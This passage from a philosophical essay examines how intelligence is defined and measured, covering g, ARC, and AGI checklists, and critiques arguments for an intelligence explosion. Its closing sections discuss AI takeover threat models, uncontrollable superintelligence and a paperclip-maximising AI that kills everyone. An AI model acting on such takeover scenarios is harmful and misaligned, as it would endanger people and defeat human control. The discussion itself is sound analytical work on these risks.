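| Matrices | 0.7 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |
| Memory span | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Psychologists work backwards from the correlations to the loadings, and they may find that no four loadings reproduce all six correlations. The claim that a single factor accounts for the scores could therefore turn out to be false. For the claim to hold, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 must be equal, and here all three come to 0.168. If these products differed by more than chance allows, one factor would not be enough.

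Psychologists usually need more than one factor to explain differences in test performance. The best-known model, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), places narrow abilities, such as induction, below broader ones, such as fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Many versions put a general factor, *g*, at the top. According to Gignac and Szodorai, *g* typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in test performance.

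### Cause or summary

A factor that fits the correlations may be a cause of the scores or just a convenient summary of them. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, state the causal version, in which general intelligence is a stable, unobservable trait that gives rise to test scores. If so, it should be possible to identify the trait without relying on test scores, perhaps in the brain. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* says that researchers regularly confuse this theoretical *g* with psychometric *g*, the statistic they calculate from scores.

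Spearman thought the cause might be a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested it might be the speed at which the brain processes information, which they can test without reasoning problems. In an inspection-time test, two lines appear briefly on a screen and the person picks the longer one. A typical healthy adult needs to see the lines for about 45 milliseconds, and people who need less time tend to do better on complex tests, with a correlation of about −0.5. This is the kind of independent evidence that Lippmann found lacking in the early intelligence tests. But a correlation of that size accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores, so speed can be at most part of the cause.

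Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, denied that it is a psychological process. A researcher can study memory in a single person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did by experimenting on himself, but *g* is calculated from differences between people. If everyone scored the same on every test, there would be no correlations from which to calculate *g*, though people could reason as well as before. Psychometric *g* is therefore a poor explanation of what makes an individual intelligent.

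One study looked for a common factor within individuals instead. Gignac and Szodorai report that 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over about six months. When a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too, although this connection was weaker than the one between different people. This makes a common cause more plausible, but the cause could be something ordinary, such as a good night's sleep.

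Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, repeat a long-standing criticism of factor analysis, the statistical method that produces *g*. Factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the correlations between test scores, but it can't rule out other causal structures that would produce the same correlations. They also describe a more cautious position, on which *g* is only shorthand for the correlations. A psychologist who takes this position can still use a child's score on one test to predict their score on the next, as Boring did, but can't say that the child did well on both *because* of *g*.

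### Correlated abilities without a common cause

In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed how a positive manifold could arise without any general factor. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that affect one another's numbers. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains the idea: each ability grows partly on its own and partly because other abilities help it. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, for example, and following explanations is a good way to learn words. If xᵢ is the level of ability *i*, its rate of growth is

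aᵢ · xᵢ · (1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ · Σ Mᵢⱼ · xᵢ · xⱼ / Kᵢ.

Here aᵢ determines how fast the ability grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ · xⱼ.

Four hypothetical children each have two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.5. Each ability has a limit it would reach without this help, and a child with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than the others to have a high limit for reasoning.

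| Child | Vocabulary without help | Reasoning without help | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Fourth | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The final levels have a correlation of 0.8, even though the limits are uncorrelated. If the abilities help each other half as much, the correlation is still 0.47, about what psychologists find in real tests. If many abilities all help one another equally, and their limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, every pair of abilities has the same correlation. A model with one general factor then fits perfectly even though no such factor exists.

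One ability can help another without getting equal help, or any, in return. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that some abilities may affect others only indirectly, and that there is evidence that growth in one mathematical skill improves another.

The two explanations make different predictions about how people develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested them on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with a larger vocabulary gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. The mutual-help model fitted these changes better than either *g* theory or investment theory, the theory that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

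That is good evidence that these two abilities help each other, but a study of two abilities on two occasions can't show that such help produces the whole positive manifold. Training studies are also a problem for the mutual-help model. Practice at remembering digits makes people much better at it, but in one study that Gignac and Szodorai cite, it did not even help them remember letters. A supporter of the model could answer that people in such studies learn a trick rather than improve their memory. To make that answer convincing, the supporter would need a way to tell a trick from a better memory without simply checking whether other abilities improved.

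### Doing something for the first time

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals through perceptual and cognitive processes. This definition does not depend on *g*. Their definition of machine intelligence is the same, except that computational algorithms replace the perceptual and cognitive processes.

The word "maximal" distinguishes what people can do from what they usually do. Intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with people's typical intellectual engagement, which suggests that many able people seldom use their ability. Under this definition, a child who ticks boxes at random in a dull test gives no evidence of their intelligence.

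The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement, which is success in a subject one has studied, and from expertise, which comes from very long practice. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Both became experts at remembering digits, but their later scores don't measure how well they would handle something new. The bar examination tests achievement, because law graduates study for it. Intelligence and academic achievement share some of their variation, but less than half.

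Gignac and Szodorai reject adaptation as a definition of intelligence, because skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. They also object that Legg and Hutter's definition does not require goals to be new. In 2024 they concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was questionable because developers often train systems on material from the tests. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the evidence they wanted, although how well it did depended on the harness.

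This definition has content if somebody decides before the test what counts as novel. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that each time a program managed something difficult, critics of AI declared that it was not thinking. Such a denial is as empty as the praise it replaces if the critic concludes from every success that the task can't have been new to the system, because then no success could count as evidence of intelligence.

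Novelty is also a matter of degree. Gignac and Szodorai require that test-takers have not practised the task itself, but allow a great deal of general learning before it. Their example of objective scoring is a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which hardly anyone could answer without having met the word. General learning is much harder to distinguish from practice for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

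The condition about processes excludes very little, because Gignac and Szodorai count any set of rules a computer follows as a computational algorithm. Block's lookup-table machine follows such rules, but it isn't intelligent under this definition because it has a stored answer to every question, so no question is new to it. Despite the word "capacity", the definition mostly describes a behavioural ability, restricted to new tasks.

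### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and regards skill as the output of intelligence. He starts from the observation that a program can become excellent at almost any single task if developers give it enough built-in rules or training data. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a good player must have learned the game with abilities that are useful elsewhere. But engineers may have given a chess program its skill, and in that case Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers.

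In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Chollet weights the tasks by how much they matter and averages over a chosen range of them. He measures everything except skill by the length of programs, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task well enough is 100 bits long.

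- **Priors** are the share of those 100 bits that the system's initial state already supplies.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the same 100 bits. If a slow learner needs to receive something twice before absorbing it, it counts twice.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share that is still missing when one has both the initial state and the shortest program that gets everything right in training.

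Chollet illustrates the last of these with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both but mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right, so handling new cases can require a longer program than the shortest one that fits the training data.

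Three invented systems reach the same skill, which counts as 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exam at the end would not distinguish the three. The ready-made program scores zero under the formula because it had nothing left to learn. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, so Chollet expects researchers to use approximations.

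The line between knowledge and intelligence is also hard to draw. Chollet wants to control for what a system knows at the start, but not for its built-in learning strategies, because those strategies are the intelligence he hopes to measure. He admits that some things could be classed as either, such as the brain mechanisms people use to navigate.

If intelligence is defined as efficient learning, "it mastered the game because it is intelligent" is more informative than if intelligence is defined as mastery. It implies that the moves were not built in, and it gives a reason to expect quick learning in the next game. But "it learned quickly because it is intelligent" becomes an empty explanation, since it only means that the system learned quickly because it learns efficiently. Explaining the quick learning requires an account of how the system learns.

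Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his paper, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only a small part of the CHC model. They give the example of inspection time, which requires no learning but correlates with ability.

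### What the ARC puzzles measure

To test for efficient learning, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first in the series of tests that now includes ARC-AGI-3. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to construct the second exactly, including its size.

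Several design features follow from the definition. Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not solve them in advance and build in the answers. Each task has few examples, which limits experience with it. He also listed the knowledge the tasks assume: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and some understanding of small numbers and simple geometry. According to a theory in developmental psychology, people are born with roughly this knowledge. The tasks use no words and no pictures of real things.

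The score, however, is the share of tasks solved. It measures skill at an unusual kind of task and is not adjusted for priors or experience. A system that solves 80% of the tasks after practising on millions of similar grids gets the same score as one that solves 80% without any practice, though under Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. To address this, Chollet says that systems with more built-in knowledge than people should not be compared with people on the test. That rule is hard to apply to language models, which have acquired an enormous amount of knowledge before they are tested.

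ARC also leaves out much of what psychologists count as intelligence, including vocabulary, speed and long-term memory, because Chollet wanted to measure only fluid reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to his formula in one respect. It counts actions, so experience within a game affects the score, although experience before the game still does not.

### A checklist of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the CHC model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, so a system that scores 100% is an AGI by their definition. They adapted tests that psychologists use for people and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

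| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
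| Storing long-term memories | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The profile contains more information than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store new memories from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers cover such gaps with "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread all its earlier work each time it starts, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Under a definition based on results, these substitutes would be acceptable if the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues object to them because they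 want to know which abilities the system has, and because they expect the substitutes to fail over days or weeks of accumulated work.

A claim that a system is an AGI in this sense could easily be false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones a favoured system lacks without openly revising the definition. It also says that the definition requires breadth across ten areas but not success under new conditions, and that the definition doesn't settle whether performance that depends on prompting should count. Hendrycks and colleagues do advise evaluators to rephrase questions, in case a company has trained its model on the test.

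The equal weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for storing memories gets nine points for its speed, and asks whether something that retains nothing can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the total is an arithmetic mean, so lacking one ability entirely lowers it by only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that amnesia could still badly impair a system with a total score of 90%. They recommend publishing the score for each ability, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

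Other weights would change the total a good deal. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the rest, it would score 74%. No experiment could show which figure is the correct measure of the model's general intelligence.

### What it takes to have a capability

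In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses, and the condition about trying allows for a model that, like a bored child, has an ability but doesn't show it.

It isn't obvious what it means for a language model to try to do something. If a model is asked to write like a six-year-old and misspells half the words, the errors don't show that it can't spell, because it wasn't trying to spell correctly. If it spells badly under an ordinary request but well after the wording changes, evaluators have to decide whether the first request failed to make it try or the second supplied some of the skill. Harding and Sharadin give a precise account, for language models, of the idea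 that a capability is what a system would succeed at if it tried, and they use it to suggest fairer comparisons between models. Their account defines a capability as a behavioural ability, because it specifies when a model would succeed, not what goes on inside it. The account can still be wrong about a given model, provided that evaluators do not attribute every failure to a lack of trying.

### Predicting success on new questions

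A capacity claim has content if it predicts performance on new tasks, as a chess rating predicts the results of future games. Lexin Zhou and colleagues built an evaluation around this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 guides for rating what a question demands, including kinds of reasoning, attention and specialised knowledge. A language model used the guides to rate each question from 0 upwards on each demand, and the team applied the method to 63 tasks and 15 language models.

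The questions' ratings do not depend on who answers them correctly. The researchers can then measure how a model's success rate falls as one demand rises, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions at level 1 for reasoning, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4. Its reasoning ability is 3, and it will probably fail most new questions at level 4, even if they come from a different test.

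Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the 18 ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. A Microsoft Research summary put its accuracy at about 88% for well-known models such as GPT-4o. It predicted better than programs that worked directly from the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. Its advantage on new tasks is the more important result, because a program can predict success on familiar kinds of questions without measuring a general ability.

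The scales also showed that some tests do not measure what their names suggest. A test of logical reasoning based on civil service examinations turned out to require specialised knowledge as well, so a low score could be due to a lack of that knowledge.

These predictions could have been wrong, so it is informative to say that a model failed a question because the question needed more reasoning than the model has, though this doesn't describe what happens when the model reasons. People also wrote the guides, so the 18 scales divide up question difficulty in ways that make sense to people, and a model might have trouble with a feature that none of them includes.

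### Taking a capacity apart

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described how to explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they are organised to produce it. An assembly line, for example, can make a complicated product because each worker does one simple job and the jobs come in the right order. Cummins thought that such an analysis explains more if the parts are much simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and if their organisation accounts for more of the result. By this standard, "she solves problems because she has a problem-solving faculty" explains nothing, since the faculty is as sophisticated as the capacity it is supposed to explain.

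The ability to multiply a two-digit number by a one-digit number consists of knowing the products of single digits, writing down the last digit of a product, carrying the other digit, and adding it to the next product. A pupil who can do all of these except carry will get 23 × 3 = 69 right, because nothing needs to be carried. For 27 × 3, she will write the 1 of 21, forget the 2, write the 6 from 2 × 3 in front of the 1, and get 61 instead of 81. If we knew only that she was weak at multiplication, we could predict that she would make some mistakes, but with this analysis we can also predict which problems she will get wrong and what she will write.

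The 52 experts' list of mental abilities doesn't explain how these abilities depend on one another or on anything simpler, so it isn't an analysis in Cummins's sense. Gignac and Szodorai criticize the list for giving examples of intelligence without a unifying idea.

Psychologists have taken some steps in that direction. In a study of people aged 7 to 19, Astrid Fry and Sandra Hale found evidence that faster processing supports a larger working memory, which in turn supports better reasoning. This account explains a complex capacity through simpler ones, and each link could have turned out to be false. But the evidence is correlational, and the account doesn't include the procedure by which people use working memory to solve a problem. A full analysis would include that procedure and predict specific wrong answers, such as 61.

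### Evidence beyond the right answer

A defender of output-based definitions can object that all these tests record outputs. Psychologists infer *g* from scores, Chollet counts correct grids, and Zhou and colleagues look at which answers are right. Talk of capacities may therefore seem to add only a name for a pattern of behaviour.

But inferring a capacity from outputs is different from defining it by them, just as a cough is a sign of an illness, not the illness itself. Researchers can also use a claim about capacities to predict more than success. The pupil who can't carry should make particular errors, and one who can should take longer over problems that need it. If researchers switched off the part of a program that does the carrying, the program should start to answer 61.

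Subasioglu and Subasioglu build this difference into their definition. They say a system mimics a capacity if it produces the usual signs of that capacity without the mechanism people normally think the capacity requires. Examining the system's architecture shows whether it is a mimic, and a mimic may be more useful than a system that has the capacity. Their "true intelligence" has six components, such as combining the senses in one shared representation. They give criteria that a system could fail for five of them. They admit that they have no independent measure of the sixth, interconnectedness, so for now a dispute about whether a system has it would be hard to settle. They also leave open whether the five testable components are enough.

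Researchers who examine a system's internal workings risk the chauvinism that Block warned against if they take the required mechanism from people and overlook a machine that does the same thing differently. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-*like* intelligence, which works by processes similar to people's, from human-*level* intelligence, which performs as well as people do. Their framework covers only human-like intelligence, so a machine that lacks the components it requires could still reach human level.

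### Lists drawn from people

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because humans are the only example of general intelligence that they recognise, so their list includes human peculiarities. A system loses points if it is slow to react to a signal or to draw circles with a mouse. The sample questions are in English. The list excludes physical skill because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choices like these always depend on what people value, because calling something "intelligent" both describes and praises it.

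Memory span is a good item in a human intelligence test because people who remember more digits also tend to reason better. A pocket calculator stores digits perfectly but can't reason. Memory span indicates general ability only in a population where the two are correlated, and we can't assume that they are in machines. Psychologists have also reported general factors in dogs and orangutans, but each factor comes from different tests and a different comparison group, so a dog's score on the dog factor doesn't correspond to a low score on the human one.

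Gignac and Szodorai therefore propose looking for the correlations anew in AI systems. They define artificial general intelligence as the variation that AI systems' scores on many different tasks have in common, which may exist at any level of performance. There is some early evidence of this shared variation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. In that case, the common cause might be only the size of the training run, which is external to the system and not a cognitive capacity.

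### Whether general intelligence is one capacity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is any single capacity for such tests to find. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, which becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they reject the idea of a single score. They argue that there are too many kinds of goals and environments, and that any way of sorting and weighting them would be arbitrary. For every formula that gives a system one level of intelligence, they argue, an equally plausible formula would give a very different level.

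They add that human beings are a strange standard for generality. People can't navigate by sensing electric fields or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Blaming a language model for failing in a desert without electricity would be like a dolphin blaming people for swimming poorly. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do.

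An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, and critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score can't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in people. Both points are sound warnings about single tests, but they apply less to a broad set of tests whose results have been shown to predict performance on new tasks.

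The argument against a single scale is strong, and the range from 44% to 74% for GPT-5 supports it, but some comparisons are still possible. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities and better in seven, so it scores higher with any positive weights. The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher only if each is better than the other at something, as is usually the case between a machine and a person.

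The lack of a natural scale also doesn't settle whether different abilities have a common cause. Physical fitness has no uniquely correct score, since one could weight running and lifting in many ways, but a stronger heart still improves performance in many sports. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several separate intelligences, and on weak correlations between skills across species. Human abilities correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, which is not weak, though van der Maas's model shows that such correlations can arise without a single source. To test for a common cause in AI systems, researchers would have to change one suspected cause, such as a model's working memory capacity, and see how many of its other abilities change.

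## Arguments that switch between the two meanings

Here is a short argument about the future of machines:

- More intelligent agents get their way.
- Machines are becoming more intelligent.
- So machines will get their way.

The argument sounds convincing because each premise is plausible in some sense of "intelligent". If an intelligent agent is one that succeeds in getting what it wants, then more intelligent agents get their way by definition. But the evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent comes mostly from tests of reasoning, memory and other cognitive capacities. On Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, for example, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4, but none of the ten abilities on the list is the ability to get one's way.

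Equivocation is using a word in two meanings within an argument, so that the conclusion doesn't follow. A standard example is "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." This is false of crows, and the error comes from "light" meaning first "not heavy" and then "pale". The mistake is harder to notice with "intelligent", because people who reason well often get more of what they want.

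In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

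That doesn't quite follow. Stalin's career shows what he achieved from one starting point in one country, whereas behavioural ability also includes what he would have achieved in other places and occupations. But Patel is right that physicists don't run the world, and that people who imagine a superintelligent machine usually picture a brilliant scientist.

### Keeping one meaning throughout

To test an argument for equivocation, replace "intelligent" with one of its meanings everywhere and check whether each premise still has support.

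| Meaning of "intelligent" | "More intelligent agents get their way" | "Machines are becoming more intelligent" |
|---|---|---|
| Successful at getting what it wants | True by definition | Needs evidence that machines increasingly get what they want |
| Good at reasoning, remembering and learning | Needs evidence that these capacities bring success | Has support from test results |

The argument is valid under either meaning, but each leaves it with a premise that nobody has yet supported. Under the capacity-based meaning, that premise is about how much a given improvement in a capacity raises success at a task. It could be true for some tasks and false for others. A chess player who can calculate further ahead will usually beat one who can't, but in noughts and crosses a careful child can always draw, even against a genius. Similarly, a shrewd customer might get a large discount on a used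 car but pays the same as everybody else in a shop with fixed prices.

Patel gives reasons to doubt that the link is strong for power. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these tasks is only weakly related to power. He adds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, whereas a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

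A reader replied that people have to divide the necessary abilities among themselves, so a physicist may know little about politics. An AI trained on the right data could have both scientific and political ability, and thousands of copies could work together towards the same goals. This is a reasonable objection to Patel's comparison with individual scientists, but it also changes the premise. The copies' success would depend on social skill, numbers and cooperation as well as on the scientific ability that current tests measure.

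### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines will leave human intelligence far behind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

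Good's definition of ultraintelligence already covers design, so he doesn't equivocate when he concludes that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. If people designed the first such machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. Someone does equivocate if they apply his conclusion to a machine that is "more intelligent than people" only because it scores higher on reasoning tests, since that machine might be a poor engineer.

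Even a machine that meets Good's definition might not start an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky notes that many people have questioned Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He treats the issue as one of growth rates, asking how much further a mind improves by reinvesting its cognitive work in itself. Suppose an improvement makes a team 50% more productive, and the team uses this to gain another 10%, and then another 1%. The team ends up about 1.67 times as productive as before (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), and then progress nearly stops.

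*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses a real attempt at self-improvement. In 1962, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without becoming radically more productive. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

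Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a part accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the whole by only 2.5%. If the part accounts for half, the same improvement adds 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he couldn't improve the parts of the brain that think of good sentences. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would improve a much larger share of the work.

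The short argument lacks a premise like this arithmetic, which connects an improvement in one capacity with success at one task and uses numbers that researchers can investigate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is also specific about the task, arguing that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Whether this would happen depends partly on how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish.

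### A theory of everything better

In 2011, Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion by imagining a "betterness explosion". In the parody, people struggle to improve things only because they lack a general theory of betterness, and whoever discovers it could improve everything, including their own ability to improve things. Nobody expects this to happen, because what makes a cup of tea better has nothing to do with what makes a car better. Hanson thought a general theory of intelligence was in much the same position, since "intelligence" covers "basically all mental tasks".

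The parody works well if "intelligence" just means success at mental tasks, because we then have no more reason to expect one discovery to improve performance at all of them than to expect one discovery to improve both tea and cars. It works less well if many mental tasks depend on a shared mechanism, because improving that mechanism would improve performance at all of them. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion needs evidence of such a mechanism, and the use of one word for all the tasks isn't evidence of it.

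In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed to look for that evidence. Hanson wrote that the key issue was how powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general are. Yudkowsky thought they were very powerful, partly because IQ tests share a common factor and people completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson replied that mental abilities could be correlated because they complement each other, because of general features of brain chemistry, or because people with different talents tend to marry. He attributed people's dominance to culture, which helps a species little until it has enough language and other support for culture, and a great deal afterwards.

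Hanson pointed out that in other fields most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He put the probability that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Their disagreement was about facts, and a better definition of intelligence would not have settled it.

### The advantage over lions

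Vinding disputed the claim that "intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions", which is trivial or false depending on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to achieve goals, then hands, spears and fences all contribute to it, and the claim means only that people do better than lions because they do better. If it means cognitive abilities, the claim is false because hands and vocal cords are also advantages.

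People often use the claim to argue that a more intelligent machine would have the same advantage over people that people have over lions. Vinding asks which cognitive abilities would help with taking over the world. His example is John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century, who reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the enemy tomorrow, he wanted to do it today. Vinding doubts that putting such a man in charge would be a good way to take over the world.

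Chimpanzees are a better comparison than lions. They also have hands and are physically much more like people, so cognitive differences probably explain more of the human advantage over them. But people gained that advantage over opponents who had little culture and no technology. Vinding notes that an AI trying to take over a technologically advanced society would face more capable opponents and have more technology to master. The comparison therefore shows that cognitive capacities can matter enormously, but not how large a cognitive advantage over people a machine would need to take over.

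### An explosion without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 so that it no longer depends on what "intelligence" means. His version requires a capacity, G, such that any increase in G brings a proportional or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. G must also be correlated with another capacity, H, that people care about. For example, G might be skill at designing AI systems, and H skill at scientific research.

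Suppose a system with a G of 100 can build one with 110. If growth is proportional, the next systems have 121, 133 and so on without limit. If each gain is half the previous one, the next systems have 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120. Which pattern is right depends on how hard it is to design better systems, so the argument could be wrong.

The correlation between G and H could also fail. It would have to continue in machines built by other machines, but a correlation found in people may not hold in machines, as with memory in pocket calculators. If each system chooses its successor only for skill at designing AI, skill at politics may not improve along with it.

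*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends talk of an intelligence explosion by treating concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means, among other things, that he could lift heavier free weights and do better on a weight machine, and it can be true even if strength has no essence. This is a good answer to anyone who says that "more intelligent" is meaningless because intelligence isn't a single thing. But an intelligence explosion also requires that intelligence help to build more intelligence, which needs separate evidence because a bundle of correlated abilities may not have that effect.

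Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless all levels of it can be put in a single order. Chalmers's version avoids some of this difficulty because only G has to be ordered. But an order isn't quite enough for exponential growth. Suppose a chess program gains 200 rating points every year. Its rating rises steadily, but the number of points it is expected to score for each point a fixed opponent scores grows exponentially, multiplying by about 3.16 each year. Someone who predicts an explosion therefore has to say what will grow quickly, such as the number of problems solved in a year.

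### General and instrumental intelligence

A well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction may also equivocate. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises:

- **The singularity claim:** People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- **The orthogonality thesis:** Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

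The argument's conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, here meaning a risk of human extinction. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any" level of intelligence can be combined with "more or less any" final goal. He compared intelligence and final goals to two axes of a graph, along which agents can vary freely. A superintelligent machine could thus have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it might kill everyone in the process. Müller and Cannon take the words "more or less" to allow for paradoxes, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent.

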